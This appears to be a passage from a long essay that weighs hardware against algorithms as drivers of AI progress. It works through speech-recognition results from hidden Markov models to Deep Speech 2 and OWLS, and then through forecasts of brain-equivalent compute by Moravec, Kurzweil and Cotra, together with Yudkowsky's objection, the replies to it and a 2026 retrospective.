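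Moravec expected methods to change as machines sped up. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were written by hand for maximum efficiency. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with many hypotheses, which involved so many parameters that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. Software for reading printed text had already made this change. On this view, better algorithms are partly a result of better hardware.

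*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a related conclusion from 70 years of AI research. It argues that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper, while systems built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject do better at first but then plateau. One example is a DARPA speech competition in the 1970s, in which statistical methods that did much more computation beat entrants that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on such knowledge.

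The history by Huang and colleagues partly supports him. In 1971 a study group recommended that recognisers draw on six levels of knowledge, from raw sound to meaning. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay system put each level in a separate module, whereas Harpy and Sphinx used a single mathematical model for everything. But its designers kept the six levels and expressed each one statistically, so they used knowledge of language as well as computation.

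In 2010 the US president's science advisers put the emphasis on algorithms. They wrote that in many areas better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors, and they named speech recognition among the fields whose algorithms had advanced remarkably in the past decade. Their figures, however, came from a production-planning problem described by Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimization. Solving it would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003:

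1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms) = 43 million

This division works because the problem and the answer stayed the same while the solving time changed. Speech recognisers, however, gave better answers in 2003 than in 1988, and the advisers conceded that such gains in quality are hard to quantify. They praised the same decade in which Fortner thought speech recognition had died.

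Moravec and Sutton could accept that new algorithms reduced error rates, since both expected faster machines to bring new algorithms into use. Their argument would be weakened only if the new algorithms had worked just as well on old machines. A cruder version of the hardware argument, that any method keeps improving as machines speed up, is easier to test.

### What each method needs from a computer

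Many early recognisers used template matching. They stored a recording of each word and compared new speech with every recording, stretching or squeezing the timing to get the best fit. A half-second word contains about 50 windows of sound, so comparing two words in full takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 steps, and comparing one word with a vocabulary of 1,000 takes 2.5 million. A 1-MIPS computer would need at least a few seconds for that. Faster hardware allowed larger vocabularies, but recordings of one person's voice still worked poorly for recognising anyone else's speech.

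A hidden Markov model instead treats each speech sound as a short series of states. At every step it assigns probabilities to staying in the current state and to moving to the next, and a probability that each state would produce the frequencies just measured. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) calls the introduction of an efficient way to train these models the biggest single advance in the field. That advance was an algorithm, although using it on large collections of speech took a lot of computing.

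One system that Hinton and colleagues used as a baseline had 9,304 states, each with a mixture of 40 Gaussian curves, for a total of 29.4 million parameters. This method needed only modest hardware, because a program could skip most of the curves at any moment and researchers could easily divide the training among many ordinary computers.

The first successful deep networks kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. The network looked at 11 neighbouring windows of sound at once and estimated how likely each state was. It used virtually all of its 45.1 million parameters at every step, 100 times per second:

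2 × 45.1e6 × 100 ≈ 9e9 FLOP/s

The computer that ran Sphinx-II in 1992 had about 115 MIPS, so it would have needed more than a minute for each second of speech. Even around 2012, a recogniser of this kind took 1.6 seconds per second of speech on an ordinary processor. Storing the parameters with 8 bits and using the processor's fastest instructions reduced that to 0.21 seconds, and a GPU reduced it to 0.07.

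Networks trained end to end replace most of the remaining parts. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that takes in the frequencies of a recording and, at each step, predicts a letter, a space, an apostrophe or a blank. Nobody has to mark where each letter occurs in the recording, because training adds up the probabilities of all the ways the right letters could line up with the sound. The same design worked for Mandarin with about 6,000 characters to choose from, without a pronunciation dictionary or special treatment of tones. The system still used a separate language model to choose between likely transcripts.

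Most of the computation for such a network goes into training. Training Deep Speech 2 took three to five days on 16 GPUs running at about 50 trillion FLOP/s, for a total of between 1e19 and 2e19 FLOP. A machine as fast as the one that ran Sphinx-II would have needed at least 2,700 years. Moravec and Sutton were right that this method was impractical until hardware became faster.

### The same recordings with a new method

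The cleanest evidence for the value of a method comes from experiments in which researchers trained old and new systems on the same speech. Hinton and colleagues report one on Switchboard, with these results on the standard test calls from 2000:

| Model of the speech sounds | Hours of training speech | Parameters | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 29 million | 23.6% |
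| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 44 million | 26.0% |
| One hidden layer, plus neighbouring windows | 309 | 45 million | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers | 309 | 45 million | 17.1% |
| Seven hidden layers, after refinements | 309 | 15 million (not counting zeros) | 16.1% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 | 102 million | 17.1% |

The best deep network made about a third fewer errors than the Gaussian mixtures when both were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. On a second set of calls, from 2003, the error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. The Gaussian mixtures needed 2,000 hours to do about as well, even with adjustments for each speaker and several passes over the recording. Switching to the deep network therefore helped at least as much as having six times the data.

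Going from one hidden layer to seven cut the error rate from 22.4% to 17.1% without adding parameters. The seven-layer network did about the same amount of arithmetic per second of speech, so this gain did not require a faster machine to run the recogniser.

Training it did depend on hardware. A GPU made training 10 to 100 times faster, so two weeks of training on a GPU would have taken between five months and nearly four years without one. Hinton and colleagues write that in the early 1990s neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were good enough to train networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Researchers could then train networks with one hidden layer, but these didn't displace Gaussian mixtures because they did slightly worse or only slightly better, as the table shows.

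Pretraining, the algorithm that revived interest in deep networks, mattered less than people had thought. Researchers first trained each layer separately to model the sounds, then taught the whole network to recognise them. On Switchboard, this first step lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. With enough transcribed speech, ordinary training from well-chosen random starting values worked nearly as well. That strengthens the case for hardware, because ordinary training was a much older algorithm. But researchers had also learned to show the network neighbouring windows and to have it predict thousands of finely divided states, and most of the gain came from these choices and from depth.

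The size of the gain also varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, calls from 2000 | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with more data) | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (wrong sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
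| English news broadcasts | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The gain was largest on Switchboard partly because the baseline there was simpler. The old system trained on 309 hours did not adapt to individual speakers, unlike the one for news broadcasts. A third is therefore probably too high an estimate of the first deep networks' gain over the best existing systems.

### The same method with more data or a larger network

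Amodei and colleagues trained one network design on randomly chosen portions of their English recordings and tested it on ordinary and noisy speech.

| Hours of training speech | Errors on ordinary speech | Errors on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

The researchers summarise this as about 40% fewer errors for every tenfold increase in data. On ordinary speech, the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53%, but the second cut them by only 39%.

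This experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more computation. Training a network on 100 times as much speech, with the same number of passes through it, takes 100 times as much computation. Someone with 12,000 hours of speech and a slow computer would have had to leave most of the recordings unused.

Changing the network's design also helped a great deal. The researchers kept the number of parameters at 38 million but replaced one recurrent layer, which passes information from one moment of the recording to another, with seven. They also added batch normalisation, which makes training easier by rescaling the signals inside the network. Together, these changes cut the error rate from 13.6% to 9.5%. According to the table, a similar reduction would have required training on five times as much speech.

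Larger networks did better too. Increasing one design from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error rate on ordinary speech from 10.6% to 7.8%. Ten years later, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, trained much larger networks on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. Their average error rate on six English tests fell from 12.1% with 250 million parameters to 6.3% with 9 billion. If errors follow a power law,

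error rate = constant × parameters^(−a)

then a comes out the same in both cases:

Deep Speech 2: ln(10.59 / 7.78) / ln(100 / 18) ≈ 0.18

OWLS: ln(12.1 / 6.3) / ln(9 / 0.25) ≈ 0.18

Each tenfold increase in size therefore removed about a third of the errors. The two designs showed similar gains despite their very different sizes, but two pairs of numbers are not enough to establish a law. The gains also shrank among the largest networks. Going from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters cut errors by 11%, about half of what the formula predicts, and on one set of audiobook recordings the 18-billion-parameter network did no better than the 9-billion one. Canary, a model trained for only four European languages, beat both on that test, with an error rate of 1.5% compared with 1.9% and 2.0%.

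The slowdown is unsurprising. Even careful transcribers disagree about some words, so word error rates must have a floor, however large the network gets. The general formula in *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) includes such a floor for a network's loss, but Chen and colleagues left it out when they fitted word error rates.

Larger networks need more computation both to train and to run, so Chen and colleagues also compared networks that used roughly the same amount of computation to run. The smallest network processed ten candidate transcripts at once, while the 9-billion-parameter one processed only one. The smallest network still had an error rate of 8.3% on difficult audiobook recordings, compared with 4.5% for the larger one. Extra computation was much more useful for running a larger, better-trained network than for processing more candidate transcripts with a small one.

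*Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a network that saves parameters by passing the sound through the same few layers repeatedly. Increasing its training data from 100 to 960 hours cut the error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 11.3% to 4.6%, and making the network wider cut it to 3.4%. On harder recordings, the extra data cut the error rate from 31.8% to 11.8%, and the wider network cut it to 9.0%. When a network starts with little training data, a tenfold increase can still remove about 60% of the errors, much as it did for Deep Speech 2.

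### The plateau as a test of the hardware argument

If faster machines improved every method, speech recognition should have advanced steadily through the 2000s. Mark Bahner, the reader who had checked Fortner's chart, expected this. In a comment on EconLog, he could not believe that running the same software on a 2010 computer, with far more memory and a faster processor than a 2001 model, would not dramatically improve recognition.

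The Switchboard record gives that idea little support, because progress was slow between 2004 and the arrival of deep networks. Computers that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become 16 times as fast between 2004 and 2010. Gaussian mixtures, the older method, were also unusually well suited to benefit from more computation, because researchers could spread their training over large clusters of machines. Yet extra computation alone evidently did little to improve them.

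Defenders of the hardware argument can reply that the right kind of hardware was missing. Individual processors had stopped getting much faster by the late 2000s, and manufacturers were putting several on each chip instead. Deep networks needed fast parallel arithmetic, which GPUs provided. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) notes that in 2009 researchers still found deep networks too slow for large tasks. The first GPU versions ran 5 to 15 times as fast, and by 2012 GPU versions ran more than 35 times as fast. The plateau in speech recognition ended in the same few years.

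That timing fits Moravec's broader claim that new methods become practical when the hardware for them arrives, but it doesn't show that hardware alone determined the date. Deep networks first gave strong results in 2009, on a small collection of read sentences, and researchers still had to work out how to apply them to conversations. People had also neglected networks for years because the shallow ones were disappointing. A few determined researchers might have ended the plateau somewhat earlier on the GPUs or clusters they already had, but a network of this kind was not feasible in 1995.

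Sutton's account fits the plateau better than the cruder hardware argument. He wrote that progress came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". But in his account of the 1970s, hidden Markov models were the statistical, computation-heavy approach, and by the 2000s they had stalled. Evidently a general method that exploits computation can also reach a plateau, so his lesson is less helpful than it seems for choosing between methods before the results are in.

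### Comparing results across papers

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the role of computing power by collecting results from 1,058 research papers. For each task, they compared each system's error rate with the amount of computation it used. They had the most data for ImageNet, the standard test for classifying photographs. Systems that used ten times as much computation made about 22% fewer errors, and differences in computation accounted for 43% of the variation in error rates. Adding the year of publication, as a rough stand-in for better algorithms, raised this to 55%.

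In that analysis, the base-10 logarithm of the error rate fell by about 0.04 with each year and by 0.11 with each tenfold increase in computation. Three years of better algorithms therefore reduced the error rate about as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

They also looked for results on Switchboard, and found 88 papers describing 16 models. Only 10 of the models had figures for the computation in one pass through the network, and only 6 had enough information about the hardware used in training. They judged this too little to analyse and gave no trend for speech. The paper's measurements come from images and text, not speech, although its introduction lists voice recognition among the successes of deep learning.

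Comparisons across papers have another weakness, which more data would not fix. Laboratories that can afford more computation may also have more recordings and more skilled researchers, so the effects of all three could be attributed to computation. Thompson and colleagues point out that finding better algorithms may itself take more computing power. In the Deep Speech 2 project, for example, faster training cut experiments from weeks to days, and the team used the time to try more designs.

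Systems can also use more computation without better hardware. Thompson and colleagues report that the computation used by the most demanding systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, mostly because developers ran more machines for longer. Moravec's argument concerns what $1,000 buys, so it covers only the growth that came from cheaper computation, not the growth that came from more spending.

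Software also affected the speed of the hardware. Deep Speech 2 used its own program for combining results from different GPUs, which made training 2.5 times as fast on the same chips. Moving one slow calculation from the main processor to the GPUs saved another 10% to 20% of the training time. These gains could count as hardware progress, since they delivered more FLOP/s, or as algorithmic progress, since they required no new chips.

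### Why the shares depend on the order

Even perfect experiments could fail to produce a single percentage for hardware. Here is an invented example with two methods and two machines:

| Invented error rates | Slow machine | Fast machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 30% | 25% |
| New method | 28% | 12% |

The error rate falls by 18 percentage points, from 30% with the old method on the slow machine to 12% with the new method on the fast one. If the machine changes first, hardware accounts for 5 points (30 to 25) and the method for 13 (25 to 12). If the method changes first, the method accounts for 2 points (30 to 28) and hardware for 16 (28 to 12). Hardware's share of the same improvement is therefore 28% or 89%, depending on which change comes first.

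Some analysts average over the possible orders, which credits hardware with 10.5 points and the method with 7.5. This divides the credit fairly but obscures the most important feature of the example, which is that 11 of the 18 points come only from having both. The faster machine alone adds 5 points, and the new method alone adds 2. To predict what a faster machine would do next year, a forecaster would have to know which method people would be running on it.

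Deep Speech 2 contains a small real example. These are error rates for networks that all had 38 million parameters:

| | One recurrent layer | Seven recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | 13.6% | 10.8% |
| With batch normalisation | 14.4% | 9.5% |

Batch normalisation made the shallow network slightly worse and the deep one better, so a researcher who had tested it only on shallow networks would have rejected it.

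The same thing happens with data. Thompson and colleagues simulated a problem with 1,000 possible explanations, only 10 of which mattered. A model given only the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A flexible model that included all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations to match it, or 175 with a technique that penalizes using too many explanations at once. In the same simulation, a model built on slightly wrong expert advice did well at first but then stopped improving, and the flexible model later overtook it. Sutton describes this pattern, which shows why a method that performs poorly on a small collection of speech can outperform others on a large one.

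In computer chess, the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the standard of play used for the comparison. Better software would have matched the winner of the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power, while twenty years of better hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. Hardware was more important by that measure. But practically no amount of hardware would have raised the 1995 program to the standard of 2015, so by that measure software looks indispensable.

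### What studies of language models add

Researchers have more data on language models than on speech recognisers, and have tried harder to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They still attributed 60% to 95% of the overall improvement to growth in compute, because developers had increased compute even faster.

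Those estimates assume that a better algorithm multiplies efficiency by the same factor for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing important innovations from small language models one at a time. Better algorithms were supposed to have made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in small models the researchers could account for a factor of less than 100, even after including innovations that others had measured.

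Most of the missing efficiency appeared only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and an older recurrent design with increasing amounts of compute. The transformers' advantage grew as compute increased. By extrapolating this trend to the largest models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to transformers. A developer with a small computer therefore gained far less from a decade of better algorithms than one with a data centre. Much of the progress in language models thus belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of the invented table.

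Speech recognition is probably similar, because its developers also switched from recurrent layers, as in Deep Speech 2, to transformers, as in OWLS. Deep Speech 2 had already reported that the best design depends on the size of the network. A more elaborate recurrent layer lost its advantage over a simple one as the networks grew, and at 100 million parameters the simple one did better and trained faster.

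The percentages themselves don't carry over from language models to speech recognition. The studies of language models measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which improves smoothly with scale, whereas word error rates on the easier speech tests are now close to the level at which the reference transcripts are unreliable. For most of the period, developers of language models could also find more text easily, while transcribed speech was much harder to get.

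### Data as a third cause

In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, Awni Hannun, who had worked on Deep Speech 2, named three main causes of the progress from 2010 to 2020: huge collections of transcribed speech, faster GPUs, and better algorithms and network designs. The amount of speech has grown enormously. For Sphinx-II, Carnegie Mellon collected hundreds of hours from thousands of volunteers, whom it rewarded with pizza and ice cream. Deep Speech 2 had about 12,000 hours of English and OWLS up to 360,000 hours in all its languages, roughly a thousand times as much as Sphinx-II. If every tenfold increase removed 40% of the errors, a thousandfold increase would remove

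1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

This is an upper estimate, because more speech of the same kind soon stops helping. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data for a network with 1 billion parameters from 22,000 to 180,000 hours in total, its error rates in several languages, including Korean, Polish and Dutch, barely changed. The error rates fell a lot when the researchers added another 180,000 hours from a different source. Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that a variety of speakers, microphones and background noises matters as much as the number of hours.

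On Switchboard, extra data explains little of the later progress. The public collections of American phone calls amount to about 2,300 hours, and the Gaussian mixture models with a 17.1% error rate had already been trained on 2,000 hours of speech. IBM's later systems trained mostly on the same collections, and their error rate had dropped to 4.3% by 2021. Better methods and the computation to run them must account for most of that fourfold reduction. Data probably contributed much more to the progress of commercial recognisers, which have to handle all kinds of speech.

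Data is a cause of progress separate from hardware, because faster chips do not produce it. When Amodei and colleagues paid people to transcribe their test recordings, each clip of about five seconds took 27 seconds of work. At that rate, transcribing 12,000 hours of speech would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years for one person working full time.

Computers make speech data cheaper to collect. Deep Speech 2 built part of its training data from long recordings with unreliable transcripts. An earlier recogniser lined up the words with the sound, and another program threw out the bad matches. This filtering reduced the error rate of the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the material. Voice services on phones also collect speech from their users. Some of the gain from data is therefore an indirect result of cheaper hardware and better recognisers, which makes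 hardware's share of the progress even harder to separate.

More hardware cannot make up for missing training data. Chen and colleagues also trained their networks to translate speech, and the training data included only one hour of Japanese speech with English translations. The largest network had 72 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it did not translate Japanese significantly better.

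## Forecasts built on brain-equivalent hardware: objections and results

Moravec's forecast of cheap brain-equivalent hardware came roughly true, but Kurzweil's more demanding one did not. The best-known later forecast, from 2020, was meant to correct their main omission by including the computation needed for training. Its predicted date now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because its author underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

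### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Forecasters who say that a computer will match the brain can mean several things. Carlsmith sorts the meanings into four groups:

- the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method
- the FLOP/s needed to do them in a way that resembles the brain's own
- the FLOP/s needed by a system that engineers or a training process could realistically find
- the brain's capacity by some analogy with a computer that engineers designed

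A forecaster would most like to know the minimum FLOP/s the tasks need by any method, but studying the brain gives only an upper limit on that number, as in Carlsmith's example of the steel bridge. Paul Christiano expected the limit to be close to the minimum for at least some tasks, those that use most of the brain's resources and that the brain does about as efficiently as possible.

If the machine has to resemble the brain, somebody must decide how closely, and across Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of simulation that choice can move the answer from 1e15 to 1e43 FLOP/s. If the number depends on what training can find, it changes from year to year with the state of machine learning. Carlsmith thinks analogies with computers either reduce to one of the first two meanings or raise problems of their own.

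Carlsmith considers only inputs and outputs, so a machine that did the brain's tasks would match it whether or not it was conscious. His 2020 examples of such tasks include solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

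Moravec revised his forecast twice. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion instructions per second, but still expected the $1,000 machine in the 2020s because computers had been improving faster.

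By 2009 Moravec was less optimistic. Grace (2015), in a post on hardware prices for AI Impacts, quotes him as saying that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. They would then match the brain between 2029 and 2039. The gap was four orders of magnitude, or about 13 doublings, so he was now assuming that capacity doubled every 18 to 27 months instead of every 12. Grace knew of no evidence for such a slowdown and found 2015 prices in line with the 1998 graph. However, Grace was pricing the cheapest arithmetic available rather than the home computers Moravec described.

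Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one brain in 2023 and that of ten billion brains in 2049. He predicted human-level AI for 2029, which left six years to finish the software. At a talk in about 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked him why hardware would stay on the same trend for decades after machines could do the research themselves. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' research was what would keep it on that trend.

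Grace questioned the $1,000 budget. A computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million, so somebody should be willing to build one long before the price falls to $1,000. A $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week would cost about 16 cents an hour. Grace therefore worked out when renting each estimate of the brain's capacity would cost $100 an hour, assuming that prices fall tenfold every four years:

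| Estimate | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted from MIPS | 3e13 | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Simulation of neurons and spikes | 1e18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Simulation of currents within neurons | 1e22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Simulation of chemicals within neurons | 1e25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

This tests the strongest hardware argument, which holds that human-level AI will appear almost as soon as somebody can afford enough computing power. If Moravec's figure was right and little else mattered, machines should have started competing with well-paid workers around 2009, but they did not. As Grace noted, passing the right level of hardware without human-level AI appearing would rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important, though hardware could still matter a great deal.

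### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the capacity needed to run a finished program, whereas Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to produce one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Epoch AI describes the approach as treating the brain as a "proof of concept": some amount of computation went into producing it, so a similar amount might train a machine.

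Cotra's main calculation starts from Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s. She multiplied it by ten because she expected networks designed by people to be less efficient than the brain, which gave 1e16 FLOP for each second of the model's experience. Networks of the time did a fairly stable amount of arithmetic per parameter, so she could convert this into a size of about 3e14 parameters, close to the brain's number of synapses. Larger networks need more training examples, and each example may be short or long:

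training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per second of experience, H is the length of one example in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α come from measurements of how much data existing networks need, and α is about 0.8.

H, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience a model needs during training before it is clear whether a change made the model better or worse. It was her biggest source of uncertainty. Predicting the next word requires very little experience per example, but if a model has to learn how to pick up a new skill over several months, one example could take months of simulated experience. The resulting estimates of training compute range from about 1e31 FLOP for short horizons to 1e38 for long ones. At 1e16 FLOP per second, even 1e31 FLOP corresponds to more than 30 million years of experience.

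She also considered three other "anchors", or biological quantities that might indicate the cost of training. The first is the computation a brain does while growing up:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds (32 years) = 1e24 FLOP

She raised this about a thousandfold, partly because existing systems needed far more practice than people do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes.

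Another anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, at 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 1e21 such animals were alive at any time:

1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5e8), but that each training example lasts years. At an average of five years per example and roughly one example per parameter, training takes about 1e33 FLOP.

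| Anchor | Training FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 1e24, raised to about 1e27 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | about 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | about 1e33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | between the short and long figures | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | about 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | about 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

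Cotra then ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP, the amount used for AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of amounts between that and 1e27. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have paid for it.

The last step was to project when the required computation would become affordable, given falling hardware prices, growing budgets and better algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

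### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought no estimate of this kind could work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argued through invented conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

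As knowledge grows, human-level AI requires less hardware, and it arrives when the rising supply of hardware meets that requirement. The brain's FLOP/s are a single data point about what evolution needed, using methods unlike those of engineers. They do not determine how much hardware engineers will need at a given time or how quickly that amount will fall.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration uses energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their FLOP/s seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details.

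The analogy goes too far, since computation is more closely tied to a task than energy is. A given program needs the same number of operations on any chip of a given type, while the energy it uses can fall a thousandfold as chips improve. But Yudkowsky also gives reasons to expect a mismatch. Few neurons can fire more than about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of operations in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps one after another, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine generally can't imitate a fast sequential one. Some tasks that take the brain a great deal of computation should therefore take a computer much less.

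Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. People keep finding methods that need less computation and rarely forget them, so a biological forecast that assumes today's methods will usually give too late a date. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky objected that she was wrong to model the improvement as steady. He argued that if algorithms halved the computation required every two or three years, two unbelievable results would follow: people with only the methods of 2017 could have trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation, and people with only the methods of 2006 could have built a program that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players.

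This is the strongest part of the essay, and later experiments on language models support it. Newer designs helped more at larger scales, so no single multiplier could describe what old methods would have needed at the largest sizes.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's median date was about 30 years after she wrote, the same gap that every AI forecast has, according to an old joke. This is a reason to be suspicious of her forecast, but it doesn't identify a mistake in it. Yudkowsky had also made a failed forecast himself. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself to superhuman level.

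### The replies

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, replied that forecasters should focus mainly on hardware because it has changed most. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI and its software has grown by only a few orders of magnitude. He cited comparisons of old and new programs on old and new machines, including the chess experiments described earlier, and said that hardware usually accounted for more of the progress than software did.

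He also thought that Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. The passage in *Mind Children* about a supercomputer before 2010 is a forecast of when the hardware would exist, and Moravec expected cheap hardware to come first and the research to follow. Moravec also didn't assume that a program would need only one lifetime's worth of training, since he expected factories to train robots' programs on much larger computers. Shulman granted that hardware had improved more slowly than Moravec and Kurzweil hoped and that AI was years behind Moravec's schedule. Still, the AI boom was using a great deal of computation and was happening at roughly the level of computing power Moravec had indicated.

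A critic doubted that any reasonable advantage in computing power would let chess-style search programs match AlphaGo, or that simple chatbots could compete with GPT-3 at any size. One therefore can't tell much about what people can do with a given amount of computing power without also knowing the algorithms. A defender of Cotra's approach replied that each algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. On that view, progress looks smooth from a distance because researchers usually find a suitable new method soon after the hardware for it becomes available. Deep networks for speech roughly fit this pattern, but nobody in the exchange explained why it should always hold.

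Other supporters read Cotra's report as setting upper and lower limits on the computation required. If computation equal to all of evolution would almost certainly be enough, and less than an insect's brain uses almost certainly would not, the requirement lies between the two, and developers were moving through that range quickly. This claim is more modest and less vulnerable to Yudkowsky's objections, but it gives a much less precise date.

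### How the 2020 forecast turned out

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened, using a 2025 review by John Crox that drew on Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, with 3.6-fold growth in computation and threefold growth in efficiency. Over six years the difference is very large:

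3.6⁶ ≈ 2,200

10.7⁶ ≈ 1.5 million

After six years, developers had nearly 700 times as much effective compute as Cotra's assumptions implied. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. Her main error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. A smaller error was that she did not allow for training runs getting longer.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of image classifiers. The computation needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't work on it directly, as they can on a narrow test. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. Cotra acknowledged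 the weakness, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a success for the method, since correcting one or two inputs would have given a forecast that looked remarkably good six years later. But the corrected date matches other people's current forecasts, not an event that has happened. Those forecasters have seen the same rapid progress that went into the corrected inputs, so some agreement is expected.

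The outcome supports part of each side's case. Yudkowsky was right that progress in knowledge was the hardest factor to forecast, and right about the direction of the error. His prediction that progress would come by a route Cotra had not imagined was less accurate, because the leading systems are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent. He named mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network at a time, as the kind of idea that might cut costs. He doubted that it would succeed, but Mixtral and many later models use it.

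Shulman was right that growth in computation would drive a great deal of progress. By Crox's figures, though, it contributed only slightly more each year than better algorithms did, and much of that growth came from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Cheaper hardware, the only source of growth shown in the crossing-lines graph, contributed less than better algorithms.

The choice of biological anchors had little effect on the forecast. Alexander reports that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's date, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. He admits that it is hard to tell whether Cotra weighted the anchors well or whether an average over 17 orders of magnitude was likely to give a reasonable date anyway.

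### What $1,000 buys

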